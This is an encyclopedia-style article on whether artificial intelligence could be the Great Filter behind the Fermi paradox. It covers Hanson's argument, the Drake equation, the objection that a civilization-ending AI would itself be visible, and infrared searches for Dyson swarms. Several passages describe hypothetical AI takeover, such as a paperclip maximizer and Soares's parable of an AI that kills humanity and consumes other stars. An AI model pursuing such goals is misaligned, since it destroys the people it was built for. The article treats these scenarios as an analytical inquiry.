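# Published proposals that artificial intelligence is the Great Filter

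## The Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and the Drake equation

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that lifeless matter will give rise to life that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term in the 1990s to describe a puzzle in astronomy. The universe contains an enormous number of places where life might begin, yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilization. Several authors have since proposed that artificial intelligence (AI) is the filter, because each civilization builds it and is then destroyed by it, usually within a few centuries. The best known of these proposals is a 2024 paper by the astronomer Michael Garrett in the journal *Acta Astronautica*. All of them depend on earlier work about extraterrestrial civilizations, particularly the Fermi paradox, Hanson's argument and a formula that the astronomer Frank Drake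 wrote in 1961.

### The Fermi paradox

Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, traces the question in his title to a lunch in the summer of 1950, when Enrico Fermi put it to a few fellow physicists. The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where intelligent life might arise and the lack of any sign of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, estimates that there are on the order of 100 billion stars in our Galaxy and as many galaxies in the observable universe. The absence of signals, artifacts or large-scale engineering from anyone else is called the Great Silence, after Brin's (1983) review *The Great Silence*.

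The Galaxy's age makes the lack of evidence for other civilizations hard to explain by distance alone. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age of about 10 billion years. Bostrom's estimate, which allows for stops to build new ships, is still only 20 million years. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a civilization on one of them could have failed repeatedly, started again, and finished settling the Galaxy long before humans existed.

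Even with slower ships, a civilization would have time to settle the Galaxy. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, modeled settlement by craft that can reach only the nearest stars. Stars drift relative to one another, the fastest at roughly 100 kilometers per second, and carry any settlements with them. That drift alone would take a civilization across the Galaxy in about 300 million years, however limited its ships. Filling in the stars behind the advancing front takes longer, but the number of settled systems needs to double only about 36 times to grow from one to 100 billion. Each doubling could take more than 250 million years and the process would still fit within the Galaxy's age.

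Bostrom considers AI-controlled, self-replicating probes a much more likely means of colonization than ships with crews. Such probes are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find. Brin also wrote that space-faring species "or their machine surrogates" should pervade the Galaxy.

Some researchers deny that there is a paradox. Radio searches have covered very little of what they would need to cover. One group, cited by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, compared them to examining a small pool's worth of seawater and concluding that the ocean has no dolphins. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' model of settlement also shows that if colonies die out after a time, Earth could sit in a large empty region of an inhabited Galaxy. These are good reasons for caution about ruling out small or distant civilizations, but they apply less to the kind Hanson's argument concerns,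 which rebuilds whole star systems as it spreads.

### Hanson's chain of steps

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, restated the paradox as a claim about probability. He set out a path from dead matter to a civilization that nobody could overlook:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
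5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A "colonization explosion" that spreads across the visible universe

Biologists can plausibly explain each early transition without making it look especially difficult, and technological optimists can do the same for the last one. Together, these accounts predict a universe full of visible civilizations, which is not what astronomers observe. At least one step must therefore be far less probable than it looks. The improbable step or steps could lie anywhere in the sequence, but the probabilities of all the steps must multiply to a number small enough to offset the number of stars.

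*The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) works through Hanson's illustration of how quickly small probabilities multiply. The illustration uses eleven steps, a finer division than the list above. The first is a suitable star and planet, the next nine are biological steps that proceed by trial and error, and the last is a civilization not destroying itself. If each biological step would typically take 30 billion years but has only 0.3 billion available, its chance of completion is about 0.3/30, or 1%. If the other two steps also have a 1% chance each, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.01¹¹, or 10⁻²². The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so the expected number of successes is about one.

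The result is very sensitive to its inputs. If each of the same eleven steps has a 10% chance of success, the combined probability is 10⁻¹¹, and the universe would contain some 100 billion expanding civilizations, about one for every galaxy.

It would help to know which steps on Earth were hard, but their timing is weak evidence. Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks, which take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails. In the rare attempts that succeed, the fourth and fifth locks take the same average time, 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is ten times as hard. Any planet with observers is like one of the successful attempts. The roughly equal gaps between major innovations in the fossil record are therefore what we would expect if several steps were hard, but they do not show how hard each step was.

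### Early and late filters

An early filter lies before the stage humanity has reached, and a late filter lies after it. If the filter is early, humanity has already been extraordinarily lucky and may have a long future. One candidate for an early filter is the origin of complex cells, which Bostrom notes took some 1.8 billion years to develop from simple ones and apparently did so only once. If the filter is late, civilizations like ours are common and nearly all of them fail. Hanson (1996) put humanity's chance of ever starting a wave of colonization at 1 in 10²⁰ if the filter lies ahead. His mailing-list message, *Re: The Great Filter*, was a reply to a correspondent who had suggested that the filter might lie ahead and had AI in mind among other dangers.

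The Great Silence fixes the approximate size of the whole filter, so evidence that one part is weak suggests that another is strong. For this reason, Bostrom wrote that finding life on Mars would be bad news. If life began independently on two planets of the same solar system, its origin cannot be very improbable, and more of the filter must lie in later steps. Fossils of a complex animal would be worse news than fossils of bacteria because they would suggest that more of the early steps are not very improbable. Bostrom would welcome a barren Mars: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit." The filter could also include hard steps both before and after the present. Hanson thought that most of it probably lay in biology, and the 1% chance of avoiding self-destruction was only one of the eleven factors in his illustration.

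### What a late filter has to stop

Few of the things that could end a civilization would make a Great Filter. Bostrom rules out a collapse that delays expansion by only a few thousand years, which is trivial on the timescale of the Galaxy. He also doubts that asteroids or supervolcanoes could be the filter, because some civilizations would escape them by luck, and a single survivor could fill the Galaxy. His preferred candidate is a technology that virtually every civilization discovers and that almost always leads to disaster.

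The filter must also stop visible expansion by anything at all, so the death of the biological species is not enough. This is the most important requirement for the proposals about AI. The colonists in Hanson's scenario may be machine intelligences, and he notes that an ecological disaster would have to strike before a civilization could move beyond its biology, for example through such machines. After that point, the loss of the biosphere would no longer prevent expansion.

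A definition by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, which Wilman and colleagues quote, has the same consequence. Under it, a late filter is anything that can keep an existing civilization from climbing the Kardashev scale, which dates from 1964 and ranks civilizations by the energy they use. A Type II civilization uses the output of a whole star, and a Type III civilization that of a whole galaxy. The scale does not require the user of the energy to be alive. An AI that killed its makers and then enclosed their star in solar collectors would therefore have ended a species without acting as a filter, which is the core of the visibility objection.

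### The Drake equation

Several of the AI proposals are expressed in terms of the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable civilizations the Galaxy holds at one time. According to the SETI Institute's *SETI 101*, Drake wrote it as an agenda for a meeting in November 1961 at the Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The table defines each factor. The ranges come from a 2018 calculation by Sandberg and colleagues, which *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) reproduces.

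| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars that form in the Galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Fraction of those stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Planets per such star with an environment suitable for life | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | Practically 0 to 1 |
| fi | Fraction of those on which intelligence appears | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Fraction of those that produce detectable signals | 0.01 to 1 |
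| L | Years for which a civilization stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The product of the first six factors is the number of new detectable civilizations per year. Drake compared the calculation to estimating the number of students at a university by multiplying the number who enter each year by the number of years they stay. The participants at Green Bank guessed that about one new civilization appears in the Galaxy per year, which makes N equal to L. At that rate, Drake's own estimate of 10,000 civilizations implies that each lasts 10,000 years.

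Astronomers can now measure the first three factors reasonably well but have almost no basis for estimating the others. This uncertainty affects how much the Great Silence needs explaining. Sandberg and colleagues carried the full uncertainty of every factor through the equation and found a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. If humanity is alone, there may be no failed civilizations for a late filter to explain. Baak and Snoek object that such calculations ignore the one civilization known to exist. When they count humanity as evidence, the chance of being alone falls to 32% for the Galaxy and 2.4% for the observable universe. Their correction is open to dispute because many authors, including Bostrom, hold that observers will always find that life arose on their own planet, whether life is common or rare.

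A late filter would reduce the factor L. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) show how the silence can put an upper limit on L. They assume a million Earth-like planets, each of which produces one technological civilization at some point in a habitable period of 5 billion years. The number of civilizations at any moment is then L divided by 5,000, so if humanity is the only one, a typical civilization lasts no more than about 5,000 years. This limit rests on optimistic assumptions and is not a forecast. If only one planet in a thousand produces a civilization, the limit rises to 5 million years. Garrett's 2024 paper reasons in the opposite direction, from a short L to a nearly empty Galaxy.

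L measures how long a civilization stays detectable, which may differ greatly from how long its founders live. *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about technosignatures, which are remotely observable signs of technology such as radio signals or waste heat. Solar collectors on an airless moon might remain recognizable for hundreds of millions of years, and automated systems might keep working after their makers were gone. Machines could also copy themselves and spread to other stars. The Drake equation leaves these possibilities out because it tacitly assumes that technology stays where it began and ends when its biosphere does. Anyone who gives L a small value because AI kills its makers therefore also assumes that the AI soon becomes undetectable.

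L is also an average, so a few very large values can dominate it. Suppose 999 civilizations in every thousand vanish after 200 years, while the thousandth leaves machines that remain detectable for 10 million years. The average is then about 10,200 years, almost all of it due to the one exception. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) reaches the related conclusion that any technosignature astronomers could detect in the Galaxy today has most likely lasted a million years or more.

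### Civilizations now and civilizations ever

The Drake equation gives the number of civilizations detectable now. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, asked how many have ever arisen. They dropped L and multiplied the number of habitable-zone planets, about 60 billion in the Galaxy, by the probability that such a planet ever produces a technological species. If that probability is greater than one in 60 billion, humanity is probably not the first such species in the Galaxy. For the observable universe, they put the threshold at about 10⁻²⁴.

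A short L reduces the number of civilizations that exist at any moment, but not the number that have ever existed. At the Green Bank rate of one new civilization per year, a lifetime of 200 years would leave about 200 in the Galaxy at once, few enough for a radio search to miss. But if that rate had held for 10 billion years, 10 billion civilizations would have come and gone. Any of them, or their machines, might have begun to spread, and at 1% of light speed, any that started more than about 20 million years ago could have reached the Sun by now.

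## The objection that an AI which destroys its makers would itself be visible

The visibility objection is that an AI which replaced its makers would itself expand through space, where astronomers could see it, so its rise cannot explain the Great Silence. This is the main reason many people who regard AI as extremely dangerous reject it as the Great Filter. Bloggers had worked out the objection by 2010, fourteen years before Garrett's paper.

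### Sources of the objection

The objection follows almost directly from Hanson's definition of the filter. An AI that spread from star to star would be what he called "expanding lasting life", whether or not anyone considered it alive.

Hanson spelled out the consequence for AI in *Beware future filters*, a post of 4 November 2010 on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he was trying to work out how much danger the silence implies. None of the more than 10²⁰ visible stars has produced a visible interstellar civilization. If even a tenth of that filter, measured in orders of magnitude, still lies ahead, humanity has less than a 1% chance of ever starting a wave of colonization. Hanson was also worried by a result in Katja Grace's newly finished undergraduate thesis on how people should reason about their own place among all possible observers. She had found that each of the three main methods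 makes a large future filter more likely.

Hanson therefore looked for disasters that could be the Great Filter. He expected many readers to suggest "unfriendly AI", the usual term at the time for an AI whose goals conflict with human flourishing. He ruled it out with an argument he credited to Grace: "we'd see the paperclips out there." The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which an AI built to make paperclips turns all the matter it can reach into them.

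Grace's own post, "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters", followed on 5 November. The editors of the EA Forum's entry on the Great Filter believe she was the first to notice the point. They add that writers often overlook it, and that even Bostrom included AI among his candidate filters.

Gregory Lewis made the best-known version of the argument in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, posted to the forum LessWrong on 22 December 2012 under the name Thrasymachus. ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI.) He republished it under his own name in January 2015 as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. Lewis started from another post by Hanson, who wrote that anyone who looks at the empty sky must allow a substantial chance of some disaster ahead, and added in parentheses that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible."

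Lewis went further and argued that two common beliefs are in tension. Someone confident that the filter lies ahead should doubt that AI is the main danger, because the many civilizations that fail at that stage have evidently not produced expanding AIs. Conversely, anyone confident that AI is the main danger should conclude that most of the filter lies behind us, because otherwise there would have been many civilizations like ours and we would see some of their AIs. A LessWrong post from August 2014, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, states the argument in its title. As humanity gets closer to building an AI that could colonize space, it becomes less plausible that AI is hard, and the case for an early filter gets stronger.

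### The premises

The objection works by assuming that AI is the Great Filter and showing that the assumption leads to a sky full of machines:

1. Many civilizations have reached the stage at which they can build AI.
2. In nearly every case, the AI destroys them.
3. In at least some of those cases, the AI continues to operate afterwards.
4. At least some of these surviving AIs expand beyond their home systems.
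5. Astronomers on Earth could detect such an expansion, and its light has had time to arrive.
6. Astronomers have detected nothing of the kind.

These statements cannot all be true. Anyone who thinks AI is the Great Filter has to keep the first two, because together they make up that claim. If few civilizations ever arose, the early steps explain the silence, and AI is hardly needed as an explanation. A defender must therefore argue that the AI dies too, that it stays where it is, or that its expansion is not visible.

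The number of civilizations matters more here than any assumption about how AIs behave. At the Green Bank rate of one new civilization a year, the Galaxy has produced 10 billion. Even if only one AI in a thousand outlives its makers, only one survivor in a thousand expands, and only one expansion in a thousand is visible from Earth, astronomers should see ten. The expected number falls below one only if the product of the three fractions is less than one in 10 billion. If the Galaxy has produced only 100 civilizations, the product need only be below one in a hundred. Modest doubts about whether AIs survive or expand would then be enough to answer the objection, but most of the filtering would have happened before AI.

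People who expect an AI to expand usually reason that more matter and energy would help it pursue almost any goal further. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a strong version of this view. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect a superintelligence to use its head start to dominate its region of the universe, at the expense of any other civilization there. The same page includes a parable by Soares in which an AI kills humanity, leaves the solar system at close to the speed of light and tears apart other stars, including the suns of young alien civilizations.

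Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss there why no alien AI has already done this to the Sun. If AIs behave this way, civilizations that build them must be rare, or so distant that no expansion has reached us yet. People at the Singularity Institute, the research organization that Yudkowsky co-founded, had reached much the same conclusion long before. One of them commented under Lewis's post that nobody there had ever thought unfriendly AI explained the filter, and that they thought it made the puzzle worse. The commenter suspected, and hoped, that some unnoticed factor makes civilizations rare.

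The objection holds even if only one AI expands, so a defender has to show that practically none do. Several later proposals try to do this with machines that stay in their home systems or spread inconspicuously. The visibility of an expansion also depends on what the machines build. Solar collectors enclosing stars would give off waste heat that infrared telescopes can search for, but a few dormant probes among the asteroids could easily escape notice.

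### Why AI differs from other late filters

Hanson's 2010 post compares AI with "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of tiny self-replicating machines that consumes everything around it. Goo that spread slowly through space could be a late filter, but goo that spread rapidly could not, for the same reason that an expanding AI could not. The technology and the fate of its makers are the same in both cases, and the difference is whether anything sets out for other stars.

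Under this test, Hanson kept slow grey goo on his list of possible filters, along with engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and hostile aliens. None of them seemed to him likely enough to be the filter. He concluded that either the whole filter lies in the past or some danger, on this list or not, is far worse than it seems.

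Engineered plagues are the clearest contrast with AI, because a physician, John Sotos, has modeled them as a Great Filter. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, describes a civilization with two numbers. E is the number of people, groups or states that have the means to end it, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. They act independently, and the first attempt always succeeds. The probability that the civilization is still communicating after y years is

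C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Half of all civilizations fall silent within about 0.7/(E × P) years. With a million capable actors (E), each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year (P), that is about 700 years. The average lifetime, L in the Drake equation, cannot exceed 1/(E × P), or 1,000 years in this case.

Some civilizations last well beyond the median, but their number halves every 700 years. After 80 halvings, or about 55,000 years, only one in 10²⁴ is left. A small yearly risk that never goes away can therefore produce a filter as large as Hanson's argument requires.

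To estimate E, the number of people on Earth able to end civilization, Sotos counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 names appeared on five or more papers. If each of those people had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilization, its median lifespan would be about 3,900 years. At one in ten million, it would be 39 years. If E grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

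Sotos also argues that every civilization would face this danger. Any species that evolved has some form of inheritance, and inheritance involves errors. A species that wants to live will learn to correct them, and anyone who can cure a genetic disease can also cause one. He expects civilizations to gain this knowledge before interstellar travel, while everyone still lives on one crowded planet.

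The weak point is the assumption that E and P stay constant for tens of thousands of years. Sotos acknowledges that better defenses would reduce E, and he treats each settled planet as a separate civilization with its own risk, so a civilization that spread out early enough might escape. Hanson raised a different doubt, that disasters of this kind might leave other primates or mammals alive, and intelligence could then evolve again.

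Unlike a pathogen, an AI that destroys its civilization could itself go on to take Hanson's final step, the colonization explosion. In this respect, AI explains the silence less well than a pathogen does, even if it is more dangerous.

Any late filter has to eliminate even the best-prepared survivors. Disasters such as wars and pandemics are unlikely to do this because they cannot seek out people in shelters, which is why Hanson recommended refuges. A hostile AI might be able to find them, but the abilities it would need to find and kill every survivor, such as long-range planning and control of industry, would also help it leave the planet.

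In Sotos's model, a machine intelligence with a civilization-ending weapon would count toward E. The model could also describe a civilization of networked machines, if malware could spread among them like a disease. Sotos thinks such malware might be comparatively easy to make, because designed software is likely to be less varied than living things. An AI that outlived its makers could therefore face a late filter of its own.

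### Independent failures and shared causes

The objection came up again in June 2026, in an exchange on X between Hanson, the economist Ben Golub, Gavin Leech and Anders Sandberg, who led the 2018 calculation on the Drake equation. Leech gave a made-up figure of 27% for the chance that an AI catastrophe leaves no visible expansion.

At that rate, a single catastrophe has a 27% chance of being silent. But if ten civilizations have independently destroyed themselves with AI, the probability that all ten cases are silent is 0.27¹⁰, or about 2 in a million. Under an early filter, no AIs ever existed, so silence is certain. Someone who initially gave the two explanations equal odds should therefore now favor the early filter by roughly 500,000 to 1.

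Treating the ten civilizations as independent is a strong assumption, however. Nobody knows how often an AI catastrophe would be silent, and whatever determines this may be the same everywhere. For example, interstellar travel may be much harder than it looks, or advanced AIs may break down for some general reason.

Suppose the probability of a silent case, q, is unknown but the same for every civilization, and that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The chance of ten silent cases is q¹⁰, which averages 1/11, or about 9%, over that range. The odds against the AI explanation are then only 11 to 1.

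Part of the difference is that q averages 50% here, not 27%. Ten independent cases at 50% each would all be silent with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the higher average accounts for a factor of nearly 500 and the shared cause for a further factor of about 93. In the extreme case, AI catastrophes are either always silent or never silent. If there is a 27% chance that they are always silent, Leech's figure is still correct for any one civilization, and the probability of ten silences is also 27%.

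| Number of AI catastrophes | All silent, if independent at 27% each | All silent, if one unknown probability applies to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 2 in a million | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | About 10⁻⁵⁷ | 1 in 101 |
| 10 billion | Effectively zero | About 1 in 10 billion |

The last row shows that a shared cause alone does not save the AI explanation. With n catastrophes, the uniform assumption gives a 1/(n + 1) probability of complete silence, which is very small because the Green Bank rate makes n very large. Only a substantial chance that q is almost exactly 1 would help. If there is a 5% chance that some general principle silences every AI, the probability of complete silence is at least 5%, however many civilizations there have been. A defender therefore needs a mechanism with practically no exceptions, because showing that a particular AI might fail to expand is not enough.

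### Unstable AIs

One possible mechanism is that AIs of this kind do not last. In the LessWrong post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, Raiden (2016) argued that an AI can have worse defects than harmful goals. Its goals might contradict one another, change whenever it examined them, or become meaningless because of something it learned about the world. Most systems with such faults would crash. But developers would keep trying to fix them, and in the process might build an AI that can improve itself a great deal without ever becoming stable. It could grow powerful enough to destroy its civilization and itself.

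Raiden thought AI had an advantage over nuclear war as an explanation for the Great Filter. A species might never threaten itself with nuclear weapons, but any advancing civilization would probably try to build AI, and building it would be difficult whatever the civilization's politics.

The commenter Turchin replied that an AI could build self-replicating probes before it collapsed. These could be simple machines that never changed and never suffered their maker's crisis. He found it implausible that, if 100,000 AIs had arisen within view, every one had failed before launching a probe. Raiden answered that an unstable AI would become less stable with each change to itself, and would probably acquire many destructive technologies before it could build a working interstellar probe. A probe capable of colonizing the Galaxy might also need to be so intelligent that it could fail in the same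 way.

Their disagreement is about numbers. If each of 100,000 AIs has a 99.99% chance of collapsing before it launches a probe, the chance that all of them collapse first is about 1 in 22,000. At 99.999%, it rises to 37%. Raiden's explanation needs failure rates about this high, and the only support for them is a guess about the order in which an AI would acquire its abilities.

Turchin raised another objection that is harder to answer. An AI that collapsed might leave some of its makers alive. They would know how to build advanced technology and have good reason to avoid AI, and one such group could later settle the Galaxy. He also suggested that an AI's smaller machines might outlast it. Even if they could not cross interstellar space on purpose, they might drift from comet to comet and spread through the Galaxy in about a billion years.

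In the same thread, James Miller, an economist at Smith College, questioned whether every civilization would build dangerous AI. Many humans fear it, so other species might too, and some might decide not to build it. He argued that a better filter would be something nobody fears, such as an undiscovered quirk of physics that makes the first radio destroy the planet. Raiden suggested that a persuasive proof of safety with a hidden flaw might reassure researchers. Turchin proposed that so many dangers arrive together, and interact, that no civilization can deal with them all in time. Miller accepted this for civilizations without a single ruler, but asked what would destroy a planet whose absolute ruler lived for 1,000 years and could ban any research.

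Instability is at least the right sort of reply, because it could apply to all AIs for the same reason. But it requires an AI that is capable of killing every member of a technological species, including any in bunkers or on other planets, yet almost never leaves a working machine behind.

### Observers in the path of expansion

Another reply is that AIs do expand, but anyone in their path would have very little time to notice. Scott Aaronson describes it in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a post about Hanson's later work on expanding civilizations. If an expansion travels at nearly the speed of light, its first light reaches a planet only shortly before the expansion does, so the inhabitants see an empty sky until just before they are destroyed. A commenter on Lewis's post calculated that machines crossing the whole Galaxy at 99.9% of light speed would arrive only about 100 years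 behind their own light. At 10% of light speed the gap would be 900,000 years, so the reply works only if the machines are extremely fast. Another commenter objected that such expansions would soon occupy the places where later civilizations might have evolved, so most civilizations that see an empty sky should have lived much earlier in the history of the universe than humans do. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a post of May 2023, imagines expansion faster than light, so that only the first civilization anywhere ever sees an empty sky, though the post concedes that such travel may be impossible. Even if some version of this reply succeeds, it does not make AI the Great Filter, because the machines would themselves be expanding, lasting life.

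### AI as a danger without being the filter

The LessWrong post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* turns the objection around and argues that AI must be fairly safe, since no alien AIs are in view. Unless humanity is unique, the post argues, something must stop civilizations from growing without limit, and it cannot be machines that seek unlimited resources. The post concludes that there is good reason to worry about the Great Filter but none to worry about the usual AI scenarios.

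The objection's weak point is the qualification "unless humanity is unique". The silence is evidence against believing both that the filter is late and that expanding AI is the main danger, but it doesn't show which belief to give up. If someone considers an early and a late filter equally likely, and independently gives a 50% chance that expanding AI is the main danger to civilizations at our stage, ruling out the combination lowers that chance to 33%. If the same person had been 90% sure of an early filter, it would fall only to 47%. The silence is therefore almost no evidence about AI for anyone who already thinks that the origin of life or of complex cells was extraordinarily improbable.

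In the June 2026 exchange, Sandberg cited *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018; *Foresight*, March 2019 issue), which develops the same tension. Its premise is that humanity can be at risk from the Great Filter or from unfriendly AI, but not both. Using Bayesian models, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in, Miller concludes that people with convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly be more optimistic than if they had such evidence for only one.

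For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity, a 20% chance that some other late filter will, and a 60% chance that neither will. An adviser is either reliable, and warns only of real dangers, or an alarmist who always warns of both. If the adviser warns only about AI, the adviser must be reliable, so AI will destroy humanity. If the adviser warns about both, the adviser must be an alarmist, because the two warnings cannot both be true, and the chance of disaster stays at 40%.

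Whether a second warning raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on what it implies about the first. Suppose that AI, another late filter and neither are equally likely at first, and that each warning simply makes its own danger ten times as likely relative to the alternatives. A warning about AI alone then gives a 92% chance of disaster, and separate warnings about both dangers give 95%. Two warnings are worse than one in this case, which is presumably why Miller says only "possibly". His premise also may not hold for an AI that killed its makers and then never left home, because that AI could be both the filter and the AI risk.

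Hanson concluded in 2010 that almost all of the filter was probably in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, though he was not willing to bet humanity's future on it. Lewis gave an example of how dangerous AI could still be in that case. A planet might have one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, which might then have one chance in ten of getting through the development of superintelligent AI. The sky would then be empty because nobody else had evolved, and humanity would still have a 90% chance of failing.

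## What searches for large-scale alien technology have ruled out

The visibility objection holds only if astronomers would have noticed a large expansion by now. The evidence for this is good for machines that capture most of a galaxy's starlight. They would make the galaxy glow in the infrared, and a survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none with that much of its starlight captured. The evidence is much weaker for single engineered stars and radio signals, and there is almost none for small, inactive probes.

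### Why energy use ends as heat

A computer or a factory takes in concentrated energy, such as sunlight or electricity, and gives off nearly all of it as heat. If the heat could not escape, the machine would get hotter until it failed. Space has no air or water to carry the heat away, so a machine there has to radiate it, whether the machine belongs to an AI or to the AI's makers.

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for this waste heat around other stars. A structure that captures a star's light became known as a Dyson sphere, but Dyson was thinking of a swarm of separate collectors. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that he knew a solid shell would be unstable.

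The temperature of a swarm depends on its size. If it captures all of a star's light, L, at a distance R and radiates the energy outward, its temperature is

T = (L / 4πR²σ)^(1/4)

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. A swarm around the Sun at Earth's distance would have a temperature of about 394 kelvins and shine most brightly at a wavelength of 7 micrometers. At 1.7 times that distance, it would be at 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, with a peak near 10 micrometers. Sunlight peaks at about 0.5 micrometers. The star would therefore fade in visible light and brighten in the mid-infrared.

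Searches for waste heat keep track of the energy with a simple balance:

α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the fraction of starlight the civilization captures, ε is energy from other sources, γ is waste heat, and ν is energy that leaves in another form, such as radio beams. Most searches set ε and ν to zero, so the waste heat equals the captured starlight. Such a search could miss a civilization that beamed most of its energy away.

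### Galaxies

The newest limits come from Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*. (Ĝ stands for "Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology".) The main difficulty is that ordinary dust absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared, as a swarm of alien energy collectors would. Curtis and colleagues therefore modeled the stars, dust and any active black hole in each of 129 nearby galaxies, using brightness measurements in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. They then checked whether adding a swarm of collectors to the model improved the fit.

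To test what they could detect, researchers added simulated waste heat from a Dyson swarm at 300 kelvins to real measurements of galaxies. They detected the heat in half of the elliptical galaxies when the swarm captured 4–5% of the starlight. In spiral galaxies, which contain more dust, the swarm had to capture about 20% for them to detect the heat in half of the galaxies.

Observations of all 129 real galaxies could be explained without a swarm. In elliptical and similar galaxies without a dominant active nucleus, the typical upper limit on captured starlight was 0.3%. The limit was much weaker, at 50–70%, in galaxies with dust-covered active nuclei. All these limits apply to swarms warmer than 100 kelvins. Because the sample is small, up to 2.6% of galaxies in general could still have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight, and up to 14.6% could have swarms that capture 5%.

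Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used a much larger sample and a simpler method. They studied 19,617 galaxies observed by WISE, an infrared satellite that surveyed the whole sky, and treated all the light at 12 or 22 micrometers as possible waste heat. This sets an upper limit on each galaxy's waste heat, typically about 2% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They concluded that at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 emits 300-kelvin waste heat equal to 21% or more of that starlight.

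Curtis and colleagues object that this method can set an upper limit but cannot detect anything. Huang and colleagues also removed galaxies with the infrared colors of starbursts or active nuclei. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres could have the same colors, so their limit is best read as applying only to galaxies without those colors.

The largest of these surveys is older and less sensitive. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, searched about 100,000 galaxies that appear large enough for WISE to resolve. The only earlier published search of this kind had covered 163 galaxies. They modeled each galaxy as a mixture of old stars and waste heat, so any emission from dust counted as waste heat. Even so, they found no galaxy with waste heat above 85% of its starlight. Fifty were above 50%, and they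 presume that these are natural galaxies forming stars at an extraordinary rate.

Radio observations can help separate such galaxies from artificial ones. Star formation produces both infrared and radio emission, and the two normally rise together. Waste heat would add only infrared, raising the ratio of infrared to radio emission, known as q. Michael Garrett applied this test to the Ĝ galaxies in *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) and concluded that Type III civilizations are very rare or absent. Chen and Garrett later looked for high-q sources in LoTSS, a low-frequency radio survey, in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (2021).

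A civilization might try to run its machines colder, because a heat engine becomes more efficient as its waste heat gets cooler. But a radiator at 30 kelvins needs 10,000 times the area of one at 300 kelvins to radiate the same heat. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by Brian Lacki for the extreme case, a galaxy enclosed in a screen barely warmer than the cosmic microwave background. The search found none among about three million galaxies. It does not rule out cold swarms that enclose only part of a galaxy.

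The time light takes to reach Earth makes little difference to these results. The typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' sample is about 270 million light years away, so astronomers see it as it was when the Milky Way was already about 97% of its present age.

These surveys greatly strengthen the objection in the case of AIs that take all the energy they can reach. Suppose each of Griffith and colleagues' 100,000 galaxies has produced 10 billion civilizations, as the Green Bank rate implies for the Milky Way, and that every civilization built an AI that destroyed it. The survey would have detected even one AI that went on to capture nearly all the starlight in its galaxy. Each AI's chance of doing so must then be below about 3 in 10¹⁵.

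But the surveys measure energy use, and machines could occupy a galaxy without using much. Griffith and colleagues point out that humanity would need about 10¹⁷ times as much solar panel area to cover the Sun, while its most distant probes would need to travel only a few thousand times as far to reach the nearest star. Interstellar travel may therefore come long before Dyson spheres. If an AI had an outpost at every one of 100 billion stars, and each used as much power as humanity does today, together they would use about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Galaxy's starlight. This is less than one ten-billionth of the best limit for any galaxy.

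### Dyson sphere candidates

Within the Milky Way, astronomers can look for waste heat from technology around individual stars. The results are harder to interpret, because dust around a star, or a galaxy behind it, can produce the same excess infrared light.

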